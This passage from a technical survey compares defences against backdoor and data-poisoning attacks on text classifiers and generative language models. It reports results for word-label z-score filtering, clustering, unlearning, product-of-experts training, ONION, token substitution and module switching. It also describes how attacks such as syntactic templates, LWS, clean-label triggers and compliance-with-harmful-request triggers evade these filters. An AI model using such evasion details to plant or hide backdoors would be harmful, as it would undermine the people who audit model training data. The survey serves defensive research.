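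The reasoning behind activation clustering supports this. When the attacker adds the trigger to a positive review and changes its label to negative, the model has to override the praise, so it reaches the negative label differently than it does for ordinary negative reviews. If the review was already negative, both the complaint and the trigger indicate the negative label, and the review's representation can be close to those of ordinary negative reviews. The trigger's count under the target label still rises, just as it would after dirty-label poisoning.

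BKI has a different weakness here, because it works best when one word dominates a prediction and these triggers spread their effect over several words. *BITE* gives this scattering of trigger words as another reason that existing defences do badly. BKI's best result, a drop of 3.7 points against the style attack, about matches DeBITE's.

He and colleagues did not test SEEP on clean-label poison. The model may well be very confident about a complaint that also contains a trigger, which would help SEEP choose its seeds. The spreading step looks more vulnerable, since the complaint's nearest neighbours are likely to be ordinary complaints.

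### Representations learned from the labels under suspicion

A further problem is that a model trained on the suspect data has fitted the labels that the defender wants to check. Dey and Islam measured how much this matters, but only on images (CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes), so their results are indirect evidence about text. The attack, FLIP, changes 3% of the labels and none of the pictures, which is enough to make a network misclassify 99.7% of test pictures of trucks that contain the trigger.

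The same simple check, which counts how many of a picture's nearest neighbours have a different label, worked much better with some representations than with others. The test was how often it ranked a randomly chosen poisoned picture as more suspicious than a clean one, for an attack that makes dogs look like cats. With representations from the poisoned network, the result was 54.6%, where guessing would give 50%. It was 96.7% with representations from a public image model that had never seen the labels, and 99.5% with the original kind of network trained on correct labels.

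But the public model made some filters worse. Activation clustering looks for a group of examples that the trigger has created and never compares an example with its label. On the same attack, its figure within the target class fell from 90.3% with the poisoned network's representations to 12.2% with those of the public model, which hadn't learned the trigger. A filter that checks examples against their labels seems to need representations from a model that wasn't trained on the poisoned data, while one that looks for the group the trigger creates needs a model that has learned the trigger.

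The Z-score is analogous to the first kind of filter because it compares labels with features that were not learned from the poisoned labels. Its features are only words or parse-tree paths. The analogy does not extend to FLIP itself, which changes only labels and so adds no trigger word to count.

Dey and Islam also found that better detection scores do not always lead to safer models. On the dog-and-cat attack, a method called Confident Learning ranked poisoned pictures above clean ones slightly more often than their filter did (95.9% against 95.1%). After both deleted the same number of pictures, the retrained network had an ASR of 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with their filter. A score averaged over the whole ranking is a poor measure of how well a method ranks the few percent of examples at the top, which are the ones a defender deletes. For the same reason, the ASR of a retrained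 model is a better guide to a text filter than the filter's detection rate.

### What each filter needs

| Filter | Trains a model on the suspect data | Needs known clean data | Needs a parser | Settings the defender must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-TOKEN | No | No | No | Cut-off (18 standard deviations) |
| Z-SEQ | No | No | Yes | Cut-off (18 standard deviations) |
| Spectral signatures | Yes | No | No | Share of examples to delete, and the target label |
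| Activation clustering | Yes | No | No | Which clusters to treat as poison |
| DAN | Yes | Yes | No | Cut-off, which clean data can supply |
| CUBE | Yes | No | No | What counts as an outlier |
| BKI | Yes (an LSTM) | No | No | Keywords per text and the sorting rule |
| SEEP | Yes | No | No | Share of seeds, number of neighbours and density threshold |

Chen and Dai describe what the spectral signatures method needs. He and colleagues chose SEEP's three settings, like the Z-defence's cut-off, using data they had poisoned themselves. They set the values using BadNet on SST-2 and kept them for the other datasets and attacks, which is some evidence that the values carry over. The density threshold is the most fragile of the three because it depends on the scale of a particular model's representations. The word filter has no comparable setting to adjust when the model changes.

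SEEP always flags some examples, at least the seeds and their neighbours, even when the data is clean. This did little harm to accuracy, which fell by 0.1 points on SST-2, 0.2 on AG News and 0.5 on QNLI, and rose slightly on OLID.

Larger models don't necessarily produce representations with clearer clusters. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) ran CUBE with Vicuna-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on poisoned question-answering data. On one dataset, WebQA, CUBE wrongly flagged many clean examples, and its silhouette scores were negative, so on average the examples lay closer to the other cluster than to their own.

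## What can be done other than deleting training examples?

All the filters described so far except DeBITE delete training examples. Other defences leave the training set as it is and change the training method, check each text that users submit, or repair the finished model.

### Unlearning a sample of the poison

Anti-backdoor learning trains a model on all the data, including the poison, and then reverses part of what the model learned. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) developed it for images in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the labels. The loss fell much faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones. For six of the nine attacks, the loss on poisoned pictures was close to zero after two passes over the data.

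Deleting the examples with the lowest loss would not be enough. Some poisoned pictures keep a high loss, and certain attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. The method therefore has two stages:

1. Early in training, whenever an example's loss drops below 0.5 (a probability of about 61% for its label), the training step changes direction and pushes the loss back up. Clean examples hover around this level, while poisoned ones tend to fall below it. At the end of this stage, the defender sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
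2. For the rest of training, the model lowers its loss on the other 99% and raises it on the 1%. All the poisoned examples link the trigger to the same label, so unlearning a small sample weakens the backdoor as a whole.

Li et al. report that the 1% sample was enough even when half the data was poisoned. Across ten image attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell close to the level of random guessing and clean accuracy hardly changed. But He et al., who compared SEEP with the method on text, write that the method significantly harms performance on ordinary data.

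The method also assumes that much more than 1% of the data is poisoned. If an attacker plants 250 examples among 100,000, at least 750 of the 1,000 examples the method sets aside are clean, and the second stage trains the model to get them wrong.

### A small model that absorbs the shortcut

In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) treat a trigger as a spurious correlation planted on purpose, as the Z-defence does. They adapt product of experts, a training method already used to stop models from relying on such correlations, into denoised product of experts (DPoE).

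DPoE trains a small model alongside the full-sized main model. The small model has only the first few layers of a model such as BERT, so its capacity is limited and it tends to learn easy clues like "tq" before it learns the task. Training combines the two models' predictions, and the defender discards the small model afterwards.

If the main model gives a label probability p and the small model gives it probability b, the combined probability of that label is proportional to:

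p × b^β

The setting β controls how much weight the small model has in the combined prediction. Training adjusts both models to make the combined prediction match the label. It raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 minus the combined probability of that label, so the main model learns little from an example that the small model already predicts well.

In this invented example, a favourable review contains "tq" and is labelled negative. Based on the praise, the main model gives the negative label a probability of only 5%.

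| Training method | Small model's probability of negative | Combined probability of negative | Push on the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No small model | 5% | 0.95 |
| Product of experts, β = 1 | 99% | 84% | 0.16 |
| Product of experts, β = 2 | 99% | 99.8% | 0.002 |
| Product of experts, β = 1, small model undecided | 50% | 5% | 0.95 |

Ordinary training pushes the main model hard towards the wrong label, and "tq" is the only clue that supports it. Once the small model has learned the trigger, most of this push disappears. If the small model is undecided, the main model trains as usual. A high β protects better, but the main model also learns less from some clean reviews that the small model classifies easily.

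When β is 1, the wrong label still has some influence. Liu and colleagues therefore add a denoising step that makes training less sensitive to wrong labels, and test four versions of it. One, R-Drop, runs each example through the main model twice with different random parts switched off and penalises disagreement between the two predictions. Another gives less weight to examples on which the small model is very confident.

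The defender also has to choose β without any data known to be clean. Liu and colleagues build a validation set from the suspect data. They treat an example as probably poisoned if the small model is very confident on it and the main model is not, and as probably clean if the reverse is true. A good β gives the main model low accuracy on the probably poisoned examples and high accuracy on the probably clean ones.

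The table shows ASRs for BERT-base in percent. Liu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data for BadNet and InsertSent and 20% for the other two attacks. In the mixed attack, each poisoned example has one of the other three triggers.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Product of experts only | DPoE with R-Drop | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BadNet | 97.8 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 11.2 |
| SST-2 | InsertSent | 99.8 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
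| SST-2 | Syntactic | 95.8 | 29.1 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| SST-2 | Mixed | 96.8 | 28.4 | 12.7 | 20.6 |
| AG News | BadNet | 100.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| AG News | InsertSent | 100.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| AG News | Syntactic | 99.8 | 12.7 | 11.3 | 5.2 |
| AG News | Mixed | 99.9 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 2.1 |

Against the Syntactic attack on AG News, DPoE lowered the ASR to 11.3%, while Z-SEQ, a counting method, left it at 99.5% in He and colleagues' 2023 experiments. The two teams prepared their data separately, but their floors for this attack are close (5.2% and 4.1%), and the gap between the two results is too large to come from small differences in set-up. DPoE's clean accuracy was 92.5%, two points below the undefended model's.

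The SST-2 figures are harder to compare. Liu and colleagues' floor for InsertSent is 21.9%, compared with 2.9% in the 2023 experiments, so the target label or the trigger sentence probably differed. Liu and colleagues also did not compare their method with the Z-defence.

DPoE also worked on Llama-2-7B. Under the Syntactic attack on SST-2, the ASR fell from 95.2% to 19.5% and clean accuracy fell from 95.9% to 93.7%.

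None of the four denoising methods was consistently best. Under the Syntactic attack on SST-2, the ASR ranged from 14.7% to 30.5% depending on the method. The main experiments leave out LWS and clean-label attacks. Clean-label poison could interfere with the choice of settings, because the main model may assign high confidence to a correctly labelled example that contains a trigger, so the example would not count as probable poison.

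### Deleting words that do not fit

ONION finds words that do not fit by measuring perplexity with a language model, usually a version of GPT-2. For a text of n words, perplexity is:

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(word | the words before it))

ONION removes each word of a text in turn, measures how far a language model's perplexity on the text falls, and deletes the words whose removal lowers it sharply. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50.

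In Liu and colleagues' tests, ONION lowered the ASR of BadNet from 97.8% to 18.8% on SST-2 and from 100.0% to 5.8% on AG News. It hardly affected the Syntactic attack, which uses fluent paraphrases and still had an ASR of 93.3% on SST-2 and 97.0% on AG News.

ONION also struggles with fixed sentences because it tests one word at a time. Removing "this" from "I watched this movie" leaves "I watched movie", which is less natural than the original. On SST-2, InsertSent kept an ASR of 92.8%. ONION also deletes useful words from clean texts, and clean accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points on SST-2 and 4 to 7 points on AG News.

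### Replacing the words that carry the meaning

Li, He and colleagues check for a trigger by changing everything in a text except the likely trigger (*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*, 2024). If the model still gives the same label after the meaning changes, something other than the meaning probably determines that label.

The method keeps punctuation, rare words and grammatical words such as "when" and "if", because a trigger is likely to be among them. It replaces the other words with words of the same part of speech that the model associates with a different label. The defender finds these replacements by giving the suspect model one word at a time and recording its predictions, much as Gardner and colleagues did to study annotators' habits.

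The backdoored model labels one of the paper's triggered reviews, "when you're in mind by heart, his story is in pain", as positive. The label stays positive after substitution changes the review to "when you're in anger by void, his rumor sucks in pain". By contrast, the label of the clean review "a loving little film of considerable appeal" changes to negative when substitution turns it into "a cutting little crazy of mad drag".

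The defender repeats the random substitution ten times. The method flags the text if the model gives the original label a probability above 90% in at least nine trials.

Li and colleagues tested it on sets of 100 triggered and 100 clean texts. With BERT-base on SST-2, it caught between 94.3% and 99.4% of the triggered texts for five sentence templates, compared with between 2.1% and 9.3% for ONION. It also caught every text with a BadNet or InsertSent trigger.

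These results measure detection, so they are not directly comparable with ASRs after retraining. The reported precision implies that the method flagged about 7% to 14% of the clean SST-2 reviews. The test sets were balanced, but if only 1 in 100 submitted texts contained a trigger, roughly nine out of ten alarms would be false.

The method also needs some clean text to identify rare words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if the trigger is in words that carry the meaning. LWS and BITE both use such words, and substitution could remove the trigger along with them.

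### Mixing the parts of two models

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for when only trained classifiers are available. It builds a new model from parts of two or more classifiers, even if all of them have backdoors. Li, Arora and colleagues argue that a backdoor depends on connections between particular parts of a network, and that separately attacked models rarely have it in the same place.

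A simplified network with two layers shows the reasoning. Suppose its original weights are W1 and W2, and fine-tuning on poisoned data adds ΔW1 and ΔW2. Ignoring a very small term, the change in the network's behaviour is:

W2·ΔW1 + ΔW2·W1

A network that takes its first layer from model i and its second from model j has the first term from one backdoor and the second term from the other. Li and colleagues prove that, on average over the two ways of swapping, such a network's outputs are at least as far from the original models' outputs as those of a network with averaged weights. The proof covers only simple linear networks, and being far from two backdoored models does not guarantee that a backdoor is gone.

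RoBERTa-large has 24 layers with six swappable parts each, 144 in total. A search program looks for an arrangement in which connected parts rarely come from the same model. The search takes 2.6 hours on an ordinary processor, and the defender can reuse the result for any model with the same architecture. The defender then uses 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose among the possible mixtures.

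On SST-2, mixing a clean model with a BadNet model gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.2%, compared with 39.3% for averaging their weights. Mixing a BadNet model with an InsertSent model left ASRs of 36.9% and 7.1% for the two triggers. Combining LWS with the Syntactic attack gave worse results, with ASRs of 58.6% and 47.2%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 96%. Mixing three models worked better than mixing two, with average ASRs below 20%.

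### The Z-defence tested again in 2025

Li and colleagues also tested the Z-defence and ONION for comparison, using RoBERTa-large and a poisoning rate of 20%. One of the datasets, MultiNLI, was not in the 2023 experiments. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | ASR: BadNet | ASR: InsertSent | ASR: LWS | ASR: Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | No defence | 95.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
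| SST-2 | Z-defence | 95.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 97.3 | 35.7 |
| SST-2 | ONION | 92.8 | 56.8 | 99.9 | 85.7 | 92.9 |
| SST-2 | Trained on clean data | 95.9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 12.8 | 16.5 |
| MultiNLI | No defence | 89.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 99.9 |
| MultiNLI | Z-defence | 89.2 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 92.2 | 50.6 |
| MultiNLI | ONION | 86.3 | 64.3 | 98.6 | 89.0 | 98.8 |
| MultiNLI | Trained on clean data | 87.6 | 12.3 | 12.6 | 26.4 | 36.9 |
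| AG News | No defence | 95.0 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| AG News | Z-defence | 95.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| AG News | ONION | 92.3 | 59.4 | 97.8 | 84.8 | 99.6 |
| AG News | Trained on clean data | 95.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The pattern matches the earlier results with BERT, including the failures against LWS and against the Syntactic attack on AG News. This is evidence that the results carry over to a larger model and a new dataset, but it isn't an independent replication because two of the five authors also worked on the 2023 paper.

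On SST-2, module switching did worse than the Z-defence against BadNet but better against LWS. For BadNet, its two-model mixtures had attack success rates of 12.2% to 41.7%, compared with 4.6% for the Z-defence. For LWS, the rates were 39.0% to 58.6%, compared with 97.3% for the Z-defence. The Z-defence needs the training data, while module switching needs at least two finished models, so the two methods suit different defenders.

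### Adding a correlation filter to these defences

Training-stage filters can be combined with test-stage defences, and the module-switching paper also describes poison detection and model repair as complementary. But the comparisons above run each defence separately, so they don't measure the ASR for a correlation filter combined with another defence.

Token substitution looks promising to combine with the Z-defence, because it works well on sentence templates, where the Z-defence is weak on AG News. ONION would probably add less, because it is best at finding odd strings, which counting already finds. The separate results are not enough to calculate how much token substitution would add, because filtering weakens the backdoor. A text with a weakly learned trigger might not keep its label after substitution, so the method might miss it.

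Token substitution could also help the filter. In all of Li and colleagues' tests, the most common grammatical structure among the flagged texts was the attacker's template. A defender who still had the training data could search it for that structure and retrain the model.

A correlation filter could also choose the examples for anti-backdoor learning to unlearn, since *Anti-Backdoor Learning* notes that other detection methods could replace its first stage. This would suit the BadNet attack, where almost all the examples Z-TOKEN flags are poisoned. But under the Syntactic attack on SST-2, Z-TOKEN flags about 13,300 poisoned reviews and 14,300 clean ones. Deleting the clean reviews does little harm, but unlearning them would train the model to get them wrong. Unlearning needs only a small sample, so the defender could use a few hundred reviews that contain the highest-scoring word.

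Filtering before DPoE could leave the main model unprotected. The small model can protect the main model only if it learns the trigger, and filtering removes most of the examples it would learn from. It might not learn the trigger from the few that remain, yet those few can still backdoor the main model, as happened with RoBERTa on QNLI.

Module switching would avoid this problem because it happens after training. A defender could train one model on filtered data and mix it with a downloaded model. Mixing two models trained on the same filtered data would be riskier, since both could learn the same backdoor from poisoned examples that the filter missed.

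## Can a statistic tell a planted trigger from a genuine clue?

The Z-defence rests on a short argument:

1. A planted trigger correlates strongly with the target label.
2. Words in clean data do not correlate strongly with any label.
3. So a word that correlates strongly with a label is probably a trigger, and the examples that contain it and have that label are probably poisoned.

The first premise holds whenever the trigger is a particular word, because the attack needs the correlation to work. The second is false as it stands. In SNLI, which nobody poisoned, "sleeping" and "outside" score above 90, while the trigger "tq" would score about 64 in SST-2 with a fifth of the data poisoned. SNLI's scores are higher partly because it is much larger, but a defender with a large dataset faces the same problem.

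He and colleagues need only a weaker premise, that clean words score much lower than triggers in the same dataset. They call the triggers "extremely distinguishable" from harmless features, based on plots of word scores in four datasets with 20% poisoned data. They acknowledge that harmless words may score above their cut-off. How often that happens depends on how strongly ordinary words correlate with a label and what causes the correlation.

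### A view on which no word should predict a label

Gardner and colleagues argue that language understanding is a competency problem, which they define as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence, so does not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, so a filter that deletes "amazing" along with "tq" has not deleted a genuine clue.

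But the claim depends on the goal. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately. Relying on the word is a flaw if the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment. Most people who would run the Z-defence want an accurate classifier.

They also allow exceptions. In a second dataset, they scored pairs of a verb and a preposition by whether the prepositional phrase attaches to the verb, as in "we ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "we ate spaghetti with meatballs". Some pairs had very lopsided counts because English grammar leaves almost no choice, and they do not treat these as artefacts. So even they need to know why a count is lopsided before calling it an artefact.

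### Why more data keeps the bias

The share of 1/(2 − r) in their model of biased collection comes from simple counting. Suppose a person who discards "wrong" examples with probability r draws 100 reviews containing "amazing", 50 positive and 50 negative, and r is 0.5. All 50 positive reviews stay, and about 25 negative ones do, so the positive share is 50/75, or 66.7%. In general:

share = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r)

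The number of examples, n, affects only how much the observed share p̂ varies around this value:

variance of p̂ = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n)

The paper's formula for this variance mistakenly squares the factor (1 − r)/(2 − r)². A share with expected value p has variance p(1 − p)/n. The z-score uses the correct formula, so the test is unaffected. When r is 0.5, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points for 100 examples and 0.47 for 10,000, so more data only makes the estimate of 66.7% more precise.

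Gardner and colleagues suggest that hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ, because they then partly cancel out, but habits that everyone shares, such as using "amazing" mostly as praise, remain.

The formula also shows why a defender cannot infer motive from the counts alone. After the invented attack on 10,000 reviews, 99.6% of the reviews containing "tq" were negative, but a rejection probability of 0.996 gives the same share with no attacker. Similarly, an annotator who writes "nobody" almost exclusively in contradictions could produce the same counts as someone who planted the word there.

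### "Amazing" as real evidence

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all these correlations alike. In his example, reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive sentiment. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" usually preserves the label, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does not. The correct label is counterfactually invariant to a word if replacing the word never changes that label. For Eisenstein, the correlations to worry about are those between a label and a feature to which the label is invariant.

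He uses a toy grammar to show how these correlations arise. Half of its sentences are about pizza and half about sushi, and a number α sets how strongly reviewers favour pizza. The positive share among pizza sentences is (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.2, 60% of pizza sentences are positive, and "pizza" gets a z-score of 20 if it occurs in 10,000 reviews. The reviewers' tastes alone would put the word above a cut-off of 18.

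Eisenstein also shows that ordinary text is unlikely to meet Gardner and colleagues' ideal. Suppose nine in ten positive reviews use a phrase like "is great" and the rest use one like "isn't disappointing". For "great" to carry no information, nine in ten negative reviews would have to use "isn't great", but then "isn't" would be a strong sign of a negative review. Both words are uninformative only if half the reviews under each label use negated phrases. Even then, replacing "great" with "disappointing" would change the correct label, so an even split between labels does not show that a word is irrelevant.

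Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that removing correlations between words and labels is insufficient and undesirable. They give an example of a training set with four phrases, "very good" and "not bad" (positive), and "very bad" and "not good" (negative). Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good". A developer could also balance the pairs, then the triples, but once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the model can learn nothing that predicts the label.

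They also think that models need default meanings. Without further context, a reader should take "amazing" as praise, and a model that never learned this would understand less. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to avoid, and concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation.

The evidence on whether balancing works is mixed. Earlier researchers found that training on a subset of SNLI that was ambiguous to models gave better generalisation than training on the original set. Gardner and colleagues found that far fewer words correlated with a label in this subset than in a random SNLI sample of the same size. In contrast, *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reports that models stayed biased after reweighting had removed most of the word-label correlations from their training data, and that the correlations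 of word pairs got worse. The texts in that study were short, and the results may differ for longer ones.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) takes a middle position. It separates features that have no bearing on the label from features that affect the label but do not determine it, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

### What the causal test leaves open

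Eisenstein's distinction helps with the second premise because it separates "awful" from "tq" even when their counts look alike, but it does not separate every planted word from every naturally occurring one. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that wrongly learns to treat "performances" as a sign of a good film. An attacker could use the same word as a trigger by adding it to positive reviews.

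| Word | Correlates with a label | Replacing it changes the correct label | An attacker planted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" | Yes | Often | No |
| "performances", from reviewers' habits | Yes | Rarely | No |
| "performances", as a clean-label trigger | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| "tq", as a trigger | Yes | Never | Yes |

The two rows for "performances" differ only in the last column, and neither the word counts nor the causal test shows what is in that column.

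### Triggers that nobody planted

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a general argument from this difficulty, using images. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels correct. A model trained on the altered dataset was more likely to predict "cat" whenever a picture contained a hat. A dataset could plausibly contain cats in hats without any attack, so they ask whether a detector should flag these pictures at all.

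An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model trained on unpoisoned data classify it as "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. Because a trigger can be any feature, and natural features can act as triggers, Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can detect backdoors without assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

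Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every attacker without assumptions about the attacker, unless the set of possible data values is very small. They stress that detection can still work in specific situations.

Text and code models have natural triggers too. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes models trained on clean program code in which tokens with high z-scores act like backdoor triggers. The researchers reconstructed triggers by searching for inputs that caused wrong outputs. Removing the high-scoring token from such a trigger weakened it much more than removing other tokens did. This supports using the z-score to find words that an attacker could exploit, but finding such a word is not evidence of an attack. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence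 (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, raises the same concern about detectors that inspect finished models, since a clean model with natural weaknesses may look tampered with.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues choose one. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with a feature when the training set contains exactly k other examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

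s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

They assume the trigger is stronger than every other feature that occurs in the same number of examples. They argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's feature first.

To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and worked out how much each training picture affected the prediction for every other picture. They then searched for groups of pictures that strongly supported one another and deleted the 10% of pictures that appeared in these groups most often. In a test with 1.5% dirty-label poison, accuracy on pictures with the trigger was 19.9% without a defence, 19.7% after activation clustering and 85.1% with their method. Their method lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 86.6% to 85.1%.

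The strongest-feature assumption appeared to hold in seven of the eight tests. In the eighth, with 5% poison, the model had learned the trigger so thoroughly that one more poisoned picture changed nothing, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. Training on random 30% samples instead of halves fixed this.

He and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, that a trigger's z-score lies far beyond those of clean words. Among equally frequent words, the z-score ranks by label share, and strength should give roughly the same ranking. But the z-score also rises with frequency. A common word with a 55% label share can outscore a trigger that appears in 250 examples, as calculated earlier, even though the common word would be nearly useless as a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues compare only features of equal frequency, so their defence of the strongest-feature assumption does not carry over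 to the z-score.

Heavy poisoning increases the z-score but can reduce the measured strength to zero. The z-score takes far less compute because it needs no training runs.

### The opposite reading of the same signal

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, treat a strong association between a word and a label as a reason not to suspect the word of being a trigger. Without access to the training data, they search for a short phrase that makes a trained classifier give the target label to texts from the other class. "Magnificent" pushes a sentiment model towards "positive", but they argue that this is not really an error. They add that an attacker would avoid such a word because it would be easy to detect.

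Their method excludes these words in two ways. First, it gives single tokens to the language model before any fine-tuning on the suspect data, and discards those the model strongly links to a label. With their thresholds, this removed 3,088 tokens for "positive" and 3,028 for "negative", out of a vocabulary of roughly 30,000. Second, it penalises any candidate that the suspect model represents similarly to clean texts of the target class. This comparison uses 50 clean film reviews per class.

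They tested this on ten copies of a small model, FLAN-T5, five of them poisoned with the phrase "Tell me seriously." The word "seriously" was among the top five single-token candidates for all five poisoned models, and the detection scores separated the poisoned models from the clean ones. Positive words such as "relief" and "thankfully" still reached the top five, so the exclusion was incomplete. The test was also small, with only one trigger phrase and ten models.

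The two readings are compatible because they rest on associations measured in different places. The Z-defence measures the association in data that the attacker may have altered. Li and colleagues measure it mainly in a model and texts that they assume the attacker never touched. A word is suspicious when the two associations differ. "Magnificent" should be associated with "positive" in both, while "seriously" is associated with it only after the poisoning.

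### What outside evidence could settle a case

*Clean reference data.* A defender could apply the same idea to word counts by comparing each shortlisted word's label share with its share in trusted text. In the earlier example, "awful" occurs in 400 of 10,000 suspect reviews, and 90% of those are negative. Suppose it also occurs in 100 of 2,500 trusted reviews, 88 of them negative. The gap is 2 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, so an attack isn't needed to explain the word's high z-score. "Tq" would not occur in the trusted reviews.

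This needs far more clean text than the 100 reviews that Li and colleagues used, which would contain "awful" only about four times. They avoid the problem by using a language model, which already encodes some information about every word. They also note that someone with a clean model for the task could just use it. A defender with thousands of clean labelled reviews is in much the same position.

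The reference text should also come from a different process than the data being tested. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words are correlated with the contradiction label in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. Comparing SNLI with another crowdsourced set would therefore make "nobody" look like a genuine clue.

A person can read the whole shortlist. Most people would immediately recognize "awful" as a genuine clue and "tq" as a planted trigger. To catch "when", the word that exposes the Syntactic attack, a reviewer would have to notice that it has no obvious connection with bad reviews. Eisenstein argues that identifying harmful correlations requires this kind of knowledge of the task.

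A reviewer can check a doubtful word by reading some of the examples that contain it. After a dirty-label attack, nearly all the reviews that contain "tq" and are labelled negative are actually favourable. In SNLI, most hypotheses that contain "nobody" are labelled correctly. Reading ten examples would usually distinguish these two cases, which the z-score cannot do.

Checking the labels would not catch a clean-label attack that uses a word like "performances", because every label is correct. The remaining evidence is where the examples came from. A correlation that comes from reviewers' habits should appear across many contributors, whereas an attacker may control only a few accounts. A careful attacker could still spread the poisoned examples more widely.

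If the defender can't tell whether a word is a planted trigger or a genuine clue, they can still weaken its correlation with the label. Suppose "performances" occurs in 1,000 positive and 200 negative reviews in a balanced set. Z-TOKEN would delete all 1,000 positive reviews containing the word, leaving it as a perfect sign of a negative review. Deleting a random 800 of them instead leaves 200 reviews under each label, so the word no longer predicts the label, even if half of the positive reviews were poisoned. Wu and colleagues removed SNLI examples on a similar principle. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias*, however, models stayed biased after rebalancing, so the defender would still need to test the trained model by adding "performances" to negative reviews and checking whether its answers change.

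## Does the method carry over to models that generate text?

The z-score requires labels that many examples share. SST-2 has only two labels, but a model that generates text learns from pairs of prompts and responses. In an instruction-tuning set, which teaches a language model to follow requests, almost every prompt can have a different response.

The defender has to sort the responses into a few kinds before counting, because treating each response as its own label does not work. In a set of 200,000 examples with no repeated responses, every response has a base rate of 1 in 200,000. Any prompt word that occurs once then scores √199,999, or about 447, for the response it happens to appear with.

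### What could replace the label

The simplest kind of response to test for is one that contains a given phrase. Many attackers want the model to produce a fixed text, such as a web address or a command, which recurs in the training data far more often than an ordinary response. Wang and colleagues give an example with 10,000 training examples, a poisoning rate of 10% and three passes over the data. The attacker's text appears 3,000 times during training, and each clean response appears three times. A defender could list the phrases that recur most often in the responses and score every prompt word against each phrase. Counting only the opening words of each response would take less computation, and would be enough to detect an attack in which every poisoned reply is "Sure".

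Refusal could also serve as the label. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for repairing backdoored models, detects refusals by keyword matching, and a defender could do the same on training data. But if the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests, the target label is compliance, which is the normal response to most prompts. Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples are refusals, and the attacker adds "tq" to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant responses. Since 95% of all responses comply, "tq" scores only 2.3. If the defender tests only the 600 harmful requests, a sixth of the responses comply, and "tq" scores 22.4.

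To test whether a word is correlated with a response's tone, each response must first be labeled by tone. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models, uses a language model to judge whether each response is strongly negative. Applied to training data, this could catch a trigger that is an ordinary topic. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), the trigger is any discussion of Joe Biden. Only 7 of about 52,000 clean instructions mention him, and poisoning 0.5% of the data adds about 260 poisoned examples. "Biden" scores about 158 for negative responses if every poisoned prompt names him, none of the 7 clean responses is negative, and 1% of all responses are negative. Adding clean examples about him weakened the attack, and would also lower the score.

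Some language-model tasks still have labels. In one of the tasks that Hughes and colleagues poison, the model must answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the Z-defence could run on that data unchanged.

In the other cases, the defender has to guess what the attacker wants. Iwahana et al. and Hughes et al. both assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim but not the trigger. A defender who counts refusals, for example, will not notice that a word is correlated with insults.

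### Why a rare output breaks the z-score

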